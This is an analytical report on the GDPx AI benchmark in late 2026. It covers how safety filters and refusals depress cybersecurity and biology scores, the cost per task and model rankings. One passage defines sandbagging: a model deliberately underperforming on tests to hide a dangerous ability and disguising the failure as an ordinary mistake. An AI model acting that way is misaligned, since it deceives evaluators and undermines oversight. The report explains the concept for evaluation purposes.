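At launch, Meta's Muse Wonder Full led the cybersecurity domain and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led biology, although Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than both overall. Kan and colleagues think these results depend heavily on safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block requests or answers flagged as dangerous. Some companies' filters are stricter than others', so a low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that its developer keeps the public from using it.

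### Filters and refusals

A safety classifier is typically a smaller AI model that reads the main model's inputs or outputs and estimates how dangerous they are. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the classifier blocks the text, whatever the main model would have done. A refusal comes from the main model, which its developer has trained to turn down certain requests. Companies can use both. Meta protects Muse Wonder Full against chemical and biological misuse with safety training and classifiers, according to Riley's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (2026).

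Whether a filter or a refusal stops an attempt hardly affects the score. An attempt stopped at the start gets zero because there is nothing to grade. One stopped halfway through might leave some finished work, which could earn a little credit in a domain with partial grading.

Filters also block legitimate work. Suppose one in 1,000 cybersecurity requests is malicious, and a filter catches 95% of the malicious requests but also blocks 1% of the legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 95 malicious ones and 999 legitimate ones, so about 91% of the blocked requests are legitimate. A stricter threshold would catch more malicious requests but also block more legitimate ones.

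Agents run into this problem more often than chatbots because they take more steps. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of steps, and one block ends the attempt, the filter has about an 18% chance of stopping an agent that needs 200 steps. At 0.5% per step, the chance is about 63%. These figures assume the steps are independent, but a filter that blocks one step of a task will probably block similar steps, so it may stop some tasks nearly every time and others never.

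GDPx measures only the downside of filters. Its tasks are presumably all legitimate work, so a block never earns a model points. A company could raise its model's score by removing the filters, and GDPx wouldn't measure the harm they had prevented.

The most capable models may also get the strictest safeguards. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking became OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" cybersecurity capability, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Because of stricter safeguards, a new model can be better at security work than its predecessor and still score lower on a public security test.

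### What the tasks involve

Arithmetic wrote the cybersecurity tasks. In a made-up example, an agent gets the code of an online shop and a complaint that customers can sometimes see each other's invoices. It has to find the cause, fix it and show that the rest of the shop still works. Attackers look for the same kind of flaw, so a classifier that is given only part of the work can't easily distinguish a repair from an attack.

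LatchBio wrote the biology tasks. An agent with only a computer can still analyse a laboratory's data. Suppose a lab has measured gene activity in 40 tumour samples, half of them from patients who took a new drug. If the lab processed all the treated samples in one week and all the others in the next, a difference between the groups could come from the equipment rather than the drug. A careless agent would miss this and report that the drug works.

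Most biology of this sort is harmless, but some biological knowledge could also help someone make a weapon, and a safety classifier has to separate the two.

Biology analysis is hard even without filters, so filters may not be the main reason for low scores. In GeneBench, an OpenAI test of long analyses in genomics and quantitative biology, agents must plan an analysis, check data quality and make any necessary corrections. GPT-5.5 scored 20.4% on it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model that OpenAI offers only to approved organisations, scored 21.6%. Both models are older than GPT-6, so current models may well do better.

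### Muse Wonder Full's lead in cybersecurity

Kan and colleagues called Muse Wonder Full the best available cybersecurity model "by a meaningful margin" at launch. Full appears to be the stronger of Meta's two Muse Wonder models, and it scored higher on GDPx overall than the ordinary Muse Wonder.

Meta trained both models to refuse requests that assist harmful acts, though the name may suggest a version without safeguards. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that the models do support defensive security work, such as finding flaws in code.

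Access to Full also depended on which Meta product a customer used. When Meta released the models in October, it offered Full to Muse Code subscribers, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). Developers who wanted to build a model into their own software through Meta's API got the ordinary Muse Wonder. A security firm that wanted to check its customers' code automatically might therefore have had to use the weaker model, even though a programmer with a Muse Code subscription could use the leading cybersecurity model.

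Kan and colleagues found Meta's models meaningfully behind the leaders once they left out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so general ability doesn't explain the win. Muse Wonder Full could still be unusually good at security work. Finding a flaw in a large program takes persistence, and Full scored 57.5% on SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, against 46.3% for Opus 5.5. But Riley notes that the SWE-Marathon figures aren't a controlled comparison. Opus 5.5 also won by 70.5% to 59% on ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a complete program from scratch. Given these mixed coding results, rivals' filters probably explain a good part of the lead.

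A model can win a domain this way even if it is much weaker than its rivals. If blocked attempts score zero, a domain score is the share of attempts that nothing blocks, multiplied by the average mark on those attempts:

| | Attempts not blocked | Average mark on those attempts | Domain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Model B | 95% | 20% | 19% |

On tasks that its filter doesn't block, Model A earns twice as much credit per task as Model B, but Model B scores higher overall. Model A might not score 40% without the filter, because the blocked tasks could be harder and it might have failed most of them anyway.

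The lead may not have lasted, because GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out later in November and both scored far higher overall than Muse Wonder Full.

### Google's lead in biology

Kan and colleagues wrote that Gemini 4 Carbon was the best biology model at launch, probably because its safety classifiers were weaker. By 26 November, Gemini 4 Neon led in biology, and they repeated the caveat, noting that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused more often.

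This explanation fits the other results. Google's models were behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's in virtually all domains in late November, so a lead in one of the few domains with frequent blocks looks suspicious. The explanation is still an inference, but anyone with access to the rollouts could test it by counting how many of each model's biology attempts ended in a block. If the OpenAI and Anthropic models mostly finished their work and got it wrong, Google's lead would be real.

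Filters in other companies' models also can't explain why Neon overtook Carbon in biology, despite scoring slightly lower overall. Neon may be particularly strong in biology, Google may have given the two models different filters, or Neon's lead may be due to chance on a small number of tasks.

Carbon's biology score might be higher than paying customers would get now. SemiAnalysis published Carbon's result while only selected cybersecurity defenders could use the model, and a company may well set looser filters for a small, trusted group than for the public. Carbon's overall score hadn't changed by late November, which suggests that SemiAnalysis hadn't retested it.

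### The leaderboards without the three domains

Kan and colleagues introduced the alternative leaderboard, which leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, by saying that models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have "sandbagged" overall scores.

In AI safety, sandbagging usually means that a model deliberately does worse on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. SemiAnalysis uses the word to mean only that filters lowered the scores. The difference matters because a block is usually visible in the rollout, whereas a model that failed on purpose would try to make the failure look like an ordinary mistake.

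| Leaderboard | Domains | Grading in finance and law | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, main | 11 | Binary | Opus 5.5 (12.0%), Gemini 4 Carbon (10.9%), GPT-6 Astra (9.6%) |
| Launch, alternative | 8 | Binary | GPT-6 Astra first, with Opus 5.5 and Carbon in the same range |
| November, main | 11 | Binary | GPT-6.2 Astra (19.3%), Fable 5.2 (16.4%); Carbon fifth (10.9%), Neon sixth (10.1%) |
| November, alternative | 8 | Partial | OpenAI first |

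At launch, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models generally held the top places on the alternative leaderboard, and Carbon was the only other model close to Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Models from SpaceXAI and Meta and the open-weight models were well behind.

Kan and colleagues were pleased that this order matched their impression of the models. The match is weak support for the order, because people's impressions also depend on which tasks they try, and SemiAnalysis's staff probably don't spend much time on biology. The better argument is that blocks distort the results in the other three domains.

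Leaving out the three domains didn't make the test much easier. GPT-6 Astra's 9.6% corresponds to about 106 points summed over eleven domains. Even if it earned all of them in the remaining eight, its alternative score would be only about 13%. Filters also can't have blocked everything Opus 5.5 tried, because it must have scored over 25 points more than GPT-6 Astra in the three omitted domains combined.

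The November scores can't be compared with the launch scores because of partial grading in finance and law. Suppose a model scores zero in both domains under binary grading and averages 10% over the eight domains. If partial grading gives it 50% in each of the two, its average rises to 22.5% for the same work.

An OpenAI model leads both November leaderboards. The alternative leaderboard leaves out the domains where classifiers matter most, so GPT-6.2 Astra's weaker classifiers can't be the only reason for OpenAI's first place. Kan and colleagues also say that filters lower the overall scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the main leaderboard probably understates how far these two are ahead of models with fewer blocks.

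### What the product does and what the model can do

Kan and colleagues think there is a case for either leaderboard. The main one reflects how filters make a model less useful for cybersecurity and biology, while the alternative is a fairer measure of intelligence.

A buyer usually has good reason to count safety classifier blocks against a model. If a hospital's security team can't get a model to examine its software, the team doesn't benefit from the model's ability to do so. For that team, the cybersecurity score is more useful than either overall ranking, and the alternative leaderboard doesn't help because it excludes cybersecurity.

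GDPx gives zero for both a blocked task and a wrong answer, but the two differ even for a buyer. The team notices a block immediately and can give the job to a person. A wrong answer may look finished, so the team could spend hours finding the mistake, or miss it and leave the hospital exposed. If two models have the same cybersecurity score, the one that loses points to blocks may therefore be safer to use than the one that loses them to errors.

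A researcher who studies capability or risk wants to know what the model can do without the filter. The alternative leaderboard compares general ability more fairly, but it leaves out the domains where a very capable model could do the most harm. SemiAnalysis could instead compare models only on tasks that every model could attempt. That would keep cybersecurity and biology in the ranking but drop the tasks that the filters blocked, which may be the ones a risk researcher cares about most.

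The more direct solution is to test the model with its safeguards off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in *Zero Energy*, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results don't reflect the performance of the public product, which has safeguards on.

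GPT-6.2 Astra itself refuses some tasks that GPT-6 Astra's classifiers blocked, so weaker filters don't always lead a model to attempt more tasks.

The shift from filters to refusals could matter more to testers and trusted customers. A developer can switch off a separate filter for an approved user without changing the model, but refusals are built into the model's behavior, so removing them may require training a different version. However, a model can be more precise than a filter because it can use the whole task as context. It might explain what it won't do and complete the rest, which would earn at least partial credit in some domains.

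### Models for vetted users

Companies can also restrict who gets a powerful model, instead of relying only on screening each request. OpenAI has done this in biology with GPT-Rosalind. To qualify, an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit and have strong safety oversight and secure, controlled access. OpenAI made the model available to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026, after a research preview.

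Some groups can get access through separate programmes. In May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access for vetted developers and US government partners who work on biodefence, public health and pandemic preparedness. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories.

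If vetting users makes malicious requests rarer, a filter blocks more harmless requests for each dangerous one it stops. In the earlier example, one in 1,000 requests was malicious, and the filter blocked 999 harmless requests to stop 95 dangerous ones. If only one in 100,000 requests from vetted users is malicious, the same filter blocks about 1,000 harmless requests to stop roughly one dangerous one. A company then has a good reason to loosen the filter. It perhaps shouldn't remove it, because a single successful misuse could be catastrophic in biology. For the newest version, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists other safeguards, in the model's behaviour and in the surrounding system, separately from trust-based access.

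A drug company that qualifies for GPT-Rosalind therefore can't learn much about its options from the biology scores of OpenAI's public models. GPT-Rosalind wasn't among the 20 models in GDPx's launch ranking. Adding it would help such companies, but it wouldn't show how much filters lower the public models' scores, because OpenAI also improved GPT-Rosalind's biology skills. On LabWorkBench, a test of help with real laboratory procedures, the GPT-Rosalind version based on GPT-5.5 scored 63.2%, against 55.8% for GPT-5.5. To isolate the effect of filters, SemiAnalysis would have to run the same model on the same tasks with and without them, which would require the developer's permission.

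## Is Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon worth its price?

At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 12.0% on GDPx and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 10.9%. Carbon cost a little over $16 per task and Opus 5.5 cost about $51, according to HelenTech's account of the ranking SemiAnalysis posted. The extra 1.1 points probably weren't worth another $35 per task to most buyers. Opus 5.5 could still be the better choice if a success was worth thousands of dollars, checking the work was expensive, or the work fell in a domain where Opus 5.5 led.

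Few people had to choose between just these two models for long, because Google opened Carbon to paying users on 10 November, and by 26 November OpenAI's models offered better scores for the money than either.

### What does cost per task include?

AI companies charge developers by the token, with one price for text the model reads (input) and a higher one for text it writes (output). An agent rereads its history at every step, and companies charge much less for this cached input, which the model has already processed. The cost of a task is the number of tokens of each kind multiplied by its price, added together.

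Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, gives Anthropic's list prices, and paddo (2026), in *Two Hours of Carbon*, gives Google's. All are in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, until 30 November | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, from 1 December | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |

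Anthropic also charges $5 per million tokens to store text in the cache. In the Claude Code sessions that Faisal described, the median request had about 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. If 140,000 of the input tokens are already cached and Anthropic adds the other 2,000 to the cache, such a request costs about 4.7 cents with Opus 5.5, compared with about 58 cents without caching. So $51 pays for roughly 1,090 of these requests with caching and 88 without.

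Long runs are disproportionately expensive because the agent rereads its history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the agent rereads about 5 million tokens over 100 steps and about 20 million over 200. At Opus 5.5's cached price, the rereading costs $1 for the 100-step run and $4 for the 200-step run. A model that works in fewer steps can therefore be much cheaper than one would expect from its token prices.

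SemiAnalysis calls cost per task, not cost per token, the "true north star metric" for pricing. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) compared Carbon and Opus 5.5 at the same prices, $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. On the Intelligence Index, Carbon cost $7.76 per task and Opus 5.5 cost $10.04. Carbon wrote 123,000 output tokens per task and Opus 5.5 wrote 173,000, but that explains only $1 of the $2.28 difference. The rest presumably comes from input tokens.

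A lower token price can also make up for higher token use. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) found that Neon writes about 15% more output tokens per task than Carbon but costs about 17% less, because its tokens are 25% cheaper.

It isn't clear whether the $16 for Carbon is based on the introductory price or the standard one. If SemiAnalysis used the introductory price, the same run has cost about $32 since 1 December, and Opus 5.5 is now 1.6 times as expensive as Carbon, not 3.2 times. The Intelligence Index is weak evidence that it did. On that index, Opus 5.5 costs 2.6 times as much as Carbon at Carbon's introductory price and 1.3 times as much at the standard price, and 2.6 is closer to the 3.2 on GDPx.

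But relative costs vary a lot from test to test. GPT-6 Astra was the cheapest of the three leaders on the Intelligence Index, at $6.25 per task, and the most expensive on GDPx, at about $54 according to TecStudio. So Carbon won't necessarily cost a third as much as Opus 5.5 on a company's own work.

### The cost-performance frontier

In the chart that Kan and colleagues published on the GDPx website at launch, six models were on the cost-performance frontier, meaning no other model beat them on both price and score. GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash were the cheapest of the six, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol were in the middle, and Carbon and Opus 5.5 were the most expensive.

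GPT-6 Astra wasn't on the frontier, because Opus 5.5 and Carbon both scored higher and cost less. Meta's Muse Wonder Full, which had no public price, isn't in the chart. It scored higher than Sol and lower than Carbon, so it would have joined the frontier if it had cost less per task than Carbon.

The highest-scoring model is always on the frontier, however expensive it is, so being on the frontier doesn't make a model good value. At launch, moving from Carbon to Opus 5.5 cost about $32 per task for each additional point, while Carbon's own 10.9 points cost about $1.50 each. At the cheaper end, GPT-6 Luna scored 5.1% with tokens that cost one-fortieth as much as Opus 5.5's.

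The chart also plots each model only once, although the reasoning setting can greatly change the cost. On the Intelligence Index, Neon at high effort matches Carbon for less than half the cost, and the next setting up scores one point higher but costs at least 65% more.

Kan and colleagues found that by 26 November OpenAI's models "entirely dominated" the frontier, with DeepSeek just making it at the very low end. Opus 5.5 and Carbon had both dropped off, because for each there was now an OpenAI model that scored at least as high and cost no more. A buyer who went by the overall GDPx score alone should therefore have chosen neither. Fable 5.2 had the second-highest score, 16.4%, but it wasn't on the frontier either, and the November post's headline calls it "smart but expensive".

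### How valuable must a success be?

Opus 5.5 costs about three times as much per task as Carbon. For the price of one Carbon task, Carbon gets 10.9 points and Opus 5.5 gets 4, so Carbon gets about 2.7 times as many points per dollar.

Points per dollar don't settle the question, though, because a buyer may care more about extra successes than about the cost of the model. Suppose the scores were success rates, each model attempted each task once, and a success was worth $V$ to the buyer. Opus 5.5 is the better choice if

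$$0.120V - 3c > 0.109V - c, \quad\text{so}\quad V > \frac{2c}{0.011} \approx 180c$$

With the unrounded costs of $16 for Carbon and $51 for Opus 5.5, Opus 5.5 is worth the extra cost only if a success is worth more than about $3,200, or about 21 hours of a professional's time at $150 an hour. Many tasks that take an expert a day wouldn't justify Opus 5.5, but a deal analysis that takes 27 hours, the average in DeepFinance, would. Carbon is worth its own cost only if a success is worth more than about $147. If Carbon now costs $32, the thresholds are about $1,700 for Opus 5.5 and $294 for Carbon.

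These thresholds assume that the published costs are for one attempt. If the costs cover all three attempts at a task, each threshold is a third as high.

GDPx scores also include partial credit, so the gap in finished tasks may differ from the gap in scores. If it were half the score gap, a finished task would have to be worth about $6,400 to justify Opus 5.5's price. Carbon might even finish more tasks than Opus 5.5, and the 1.1-point score gap could be due to chance. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing how the decision works than for setting an exact price.

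### Checking the work and trying again

Someone usually has to check whether an attempt succeeded, and this can cost more than the model. If a buyer gives each task to a model once and checks every result, checking costs the same with either model and doesn't affect the choice. The cost of checking does affect the choice if the buyer keeps making attempts until it has a certain number of successes.

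The cloud company DoiT recommends comparing models by their expected cost per solved task, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. Adding the cost of checking to each attempt gives these results, again treating the scores as success rates:

| Cost of checking one attempt | Cost per success with Carbon | Cost per success with Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $147 | $425 |
| $100 | $1,064 | $1,258 |
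| $331 | about $3,180 | about $3,180 |
| $1,000 | $9,321 | $8,758 |

Opus 5.5 becomes cheaper once a check costs more than about $331, or a little over two hours at $150 an hour. If Carbon costs $32, the threshold is about $156. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests will rarely spend that much on a check, but a lawyer reading a long memo and its sources easily could.

Unnoticed errors also favour the more accurate model. DoiT separately counts the cost of fixing them. If every failure went unnoticed and later cost $2,000 to fix, the threshold for Opus 5.5 would fall from about $3,200 to $1,200, because each additional success would also prevent a $2,000 loss. But with success rates near 12%, neither model would be safe to use without checking its work.

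When the work is easy to check, a buyer can take advantage of Carbon's lower price by making several attempts. Three attempts with Carbon cost about $48, slightly less than one with Opus 5.5. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 29% of the time, compared with 12% for one Opus 5.5 attempt. A buyer who stopped at the first success would spend about $43 on average.

The real figure is lower, because a model tends to solve the same tasks each time. But the second and third attempts together only have to solve another 1.1% of tasks to match Opus 5.5. That seems likely, since even the most reliable model on APEX-Agents solved many tasks on some runs but not others.

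A buyer can also start with Carbon and give Opus 5.5 only the tasks that Carbon fails. This costs about $61 per task on average, $10 more than using Opus 5.5 alone. If the two models' failures were independent, the success rate would be about 22%. The models lead in different domains, so they probably fail at somewhat different tasks, which is an advantage over running Carbon twice.

### Choosing by domain

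Opus 5.5 leads in some domains and Carbon in others, and the overall gap of 1.1 points combines them all. Suppose Opus 5.5 led Carbon by 10 points in chip design, one of the three domains where Kan and colleagues ranked it first at launch. If the costs were the same as overall, Opus 5.5 would be worth its price if a success was worth only $350. With a 5-point lead, the threshold would be $700.

In software engineering and biology, Opus 5.5 scored lower than Carbon and cost more, so on these results it wouldn't have been worth choosing, however valuable the work was.

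Carbon also looks less attractive without cybersecurity, biology and alignment, because TecStudio reported that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 then move ahead of it. Across all eleven domains, Sol was on the frontier with a lower score than Carbon, so it must have cost less. A company that did no work in those three domains should probably have tried Sol first, unless it mainly needed software engineering.

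Domain scores could also matter after November. GPT-6.2 Astra leads overall but is weak in software engineering, so a software company may still get more for its money from another model. The GDPx website's chart can show a single domain, which is more useful to such a company than the overall frontier.

### Changing prices and subscriptions

Price comparisons like this one go out of date quickly. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023. At that rate, performance that costs $51 would cost about $27 three months later and $4 after a year.

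Buyers may not save that much on real work. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that token prices adjusted for model quality fell by about half per year, but the price per completed task stopped falling. Reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The two studies use different methods and benchmarks, so they don't directly contradict each other. Buyers should still be wary of assuming that a budget for long agent tasks will go much further next year.

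List prices also don't apply to people who pay for a subscription. Franzen reported that Google's AI Ultra plan, which includes Carbon, costs $99.99 or $199.99 a month in the US, depending on the usage limit. On the $99.99 plan, paddo ran Carbon in four parallel sessions to fix problems in a large codebase. The sessions finished 13 runs before using up the quota in about two hours, and four unfinished runs were lost. The quota was due to reset about two hours later.

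A subscriber pays nothing extra for another task until the quota runs out, and then has to wait. Someone who runs a few tasks a day may therefore pay far less per task than GDPx's figures and have no financial reason to prefer the cheaper model. A company that runs thousands of tasks will usually need metered access, where the difference between $16 and $51 per task comes to $35,000 per thousand tasks.

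## Do GDPx scores agree with the results published at the November 2026 model launches?

GDPx and the launch results mostly agree that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were the two strongest models on general release in late November 2026. They differ on Gemini 4 Neon, which ranked first on several tests in Google's launch results but sixth on GDPx, just behind the older Gemini 4 Carbon.

Kan and colleagues gave these places and scores on 26 November:

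| Place | Model | GDPx score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 19.3% |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 16.4% |
| 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% |
| 6 | Gemini 4 Neon | 10.1% |

Carbon was the best model from outside OpenAI and Anthropic, so the models in third and fourth place must come from those two companies. Claude Opus 5.5 holds one of those places if its launch score of 12.0% still stands. The other probably belongs to GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model that OpenAI released alongside Astra. Alibaba and Moonshot also released new models in November, but Neon placed sixth, so neither company's models can have scored above 10.1%.

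### Claude Fable 5.2 and the Remote Labor Index

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, compares it with four older models on 14 tests. For three of these, on cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic reports the results of a different model, Mythos 5.2. Fable 5.2 leads on nine of the other eleven. Carbon beats it on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and Opus 5.5 has a higher Elo rating on AA-Briefcase.

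Fable 5.2 has an especially large lead on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), with 41.3% against 21.3% for Opus 5.5, which came second. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI built this test from 240 real projects by freelancers on the job platform Upwork. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the projects cover 23 fields, including 3D modelling, architecture, video and web applications. They took professionals 28.9 hours on average and were worth more than $144,000 in total, or about $600 each.

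The agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Human reviewers compare it with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects that pass, with no partial credit. In Dunham's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026), a researcher who worked on the index gives the example of a beautiful window design that a client won't pay for if the dimensions are wrong.

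The best agent's RLI score was 2.5% in October 2025 and 4.17% in mid-June 2026, when Dunham reported that the number had barely moved. In July, Fable 5 reached 16.1%. Part of that jump may come from the setup rather than the model. Fable 5 had a better harness, in which a second agent inspects the work like a demanding client and sends it back for changes. It also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other models had $50.

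GDPx ranks the four models with RLI results on Anthropic's page in the same order:

| Model | Remote Labor Index | GDPx |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 9.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 8.5% |

The RLI samples ordinary freelance work, much of it design, while GDPx consists of very hard tasks in fields such as chip design and biology. Because the tests have so little in common, the matching order is better evidence of a general improvement in Fable 5.2 than a result from another coding test would be. But the comparison covers only four models, and the middle two are almost tied on the RLI.

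### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists some of the results OpenAI put forward:

- On Agents' Last Exam, the broad test of professional work from Berkeley, Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra. It also scored 5.5 points more than Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost.
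- On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific research at the command line, it set a new record, 9 points above GPT-6 Astra.
- It also set a record on the Vals Science Index, where models interpret biological data and run experiments on a simulated system.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also puts Astra first on Terminal-Bench-Science.

GPT-6.2 Astra's lead on Agents' Last Exam looks smaller against other rivals. Google DeepMind's page for Gemini 4 lists scores on version 1.1 of the exam of 73.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 77.4% for Carbon. If OpenAI used the same version, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 78.3%, less than a point above Carbon. On GDPx, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Carbon by 8.4 points.

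Astra's GDPx score is twice its predecessor's. That is hard to compare with a gain of 5 or 9 points on an easier test, because a point means something different at the bottom of the scale than in the middle. Converting the scores to odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, makes the comparison a little fairer. For example, a score of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25.

| New model and predecessor | Test | Old score | New score | Odds multiplied by |
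|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 | Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 41.3% | 3.2 |
| | Terminal-Bench-Science | 52.6% | 74.6% | 2.6 |
| | FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 32.4% | 49.1% | 2.0 |
| | GDPx | 8.5% | 16.4% | 2.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench-Science | 63.3% | about 72% | 1.5 |
| | Agents' Last Exam | 73.1% | about 78% | 1.3 |
| | GDPx | 9.6% | 19.3% | 2.3 |

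This comparison is rough because some of these scores include partial credit. Fable's improvement on GDPx is within the range of Anthropic's own results, but Astra's is larger than expected from OpenAI's results. GPT-6.2 Astra's weaker safety classifiers may explain part of the difference. SemiAnalysis's choice of tasks may also explain part of it, if some were picked because GPT-6 Astra failed them.

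Other tests support SemiAnalysis's finding that Astra is weak in software engineering. Artificial Analysis found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra on its Coding Agent Index, and Sol scored 3 points lower than its predecessor. Much of Sol's drop came from one component test, in which it left out key facts more often.

### Gemini 4 Neon

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November as a mid-priced model between the fast Hydrogen and the flagship Carbon. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Google's chief AI architect, Kavukcuoglu (2026), wrote that it offers frontier-level intelligence for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost.

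Deccan Chronicle's *Google Introduces New Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* (2026) reports that Neon beat Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol on most of the tests Google listed. Neon's tokens cost less than Opus 5.5's and more than Sol's, so the comparison is reasonable on price. But it doesn't show that Neon is the best model overall, because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were already available.

Google also reported that Neon came first on AutomationBench, with 56.3%, and on tests of legal research and tax work, according to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026). Strength in these areas would hardly help Neon on GDPx. AutomationBench covers routine work in departments such as sales, marketing and customer support, where an agent might update records in several business apps. GDPx has no domain for that kind of work or for tax, and nearly every model scored zero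 in its legal domain at launch.

### Two independent indexes

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests. Carbon took first place in October, but Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Neon overtook it in November.

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates how hard each benchmark is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Hong reports that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of this index.

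| Model | GDPx, 26 November | Artificial Analysis index | Epoch index | Do the rankings agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 19.3% (1st) | about 62 (2nd) | Roughly tied for 1st | Yes, in the top two |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 16.4% (2nd) | 65 (1st) | Roughly tied for 1st | Yes, in the top two |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | 59 | | No, above both Gemini models only on GDPx |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% (5th) | 60 | | No, above Neon only on GDPx |
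| Gemini 4 Neon | 10.1% (6th) | 61 (3rd) | | No, third on one and sixth on the other |

GDPx and the Artificial Analysis index rank Opus 5.5, Carbon and Neon in opposite orders. But the three models score within two points of each other on both, so small changes in either test could reorder them.

The order of Carbon and Neon may depend on Neon's reasoning setting, because Neon beats Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index only at its highest setting, xhigh. If SemiAnalysis used the default setting, high, their index scores would suggest about the same GDPx score for both, and their GDPx scores differed by only 0.8 points.

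The tests differ more on how far ahead the leaders are. GPT-6.2 Astra is about one point ahead of Neon on the Artificial Analysis index, but its GDPx score is almost twice Neon's.

The contents of the index explain some of this. Artificial Analysis gives 25% of the weight to two question-and-answer tests of knowledge and reasoning, and one component rewards models for declining to answer instead of guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer correctly. If it guessed on only 20%, its index score would be about two points higher. GDPx doesn't score guessing separately.

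### How a launch table can flatter a model

A company can make its model look good just by choosing which tests to include. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both published tables with results for Carbon and Opus 5.5, and Carbon looks clearly better in Google's table but about equal to Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's. Google's table has scores for both models on 16 tests, and Carbon wins 14 of them. Anthropic's has scores for both on seven tests, and each model wins three. On the seventh, AA-Briefcase, Carbon meets slightly more requirements but Opus 5.5 has the higher Elo rating.

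There are now so many benchmarks that most leading companies can find a few on which their models do well. Gemini 4 Argon scored 38.3% on Surge AI's GDP.xlsx, a test of spreadsheet work, ahead of Opus 5.5 (30.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (22.9%), but it scored lower than both on GDPx.

Even on the same test, a model's score can differ between tables:

| Test | Model | Anthropic's table | Google's table |
|---|---|---|---|
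| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | 43.3% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 68.1% | 63.3% |
| OSWorld 2.1 (using a computer) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 76.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | 80.9% |

Fable 5.1 scores higher in the table from Anthropic, its maker, than in Google's both times. On OSWorld, it is ahead of GPT-6 Astra in Anthropic's table but behind it in Google's. Different settings or harnesses probably explain the gaps. Anthropic generally used each model's highest reasoning setting, whereas Google took its Terminal-Bench-Science scores from Artificial Analysis.

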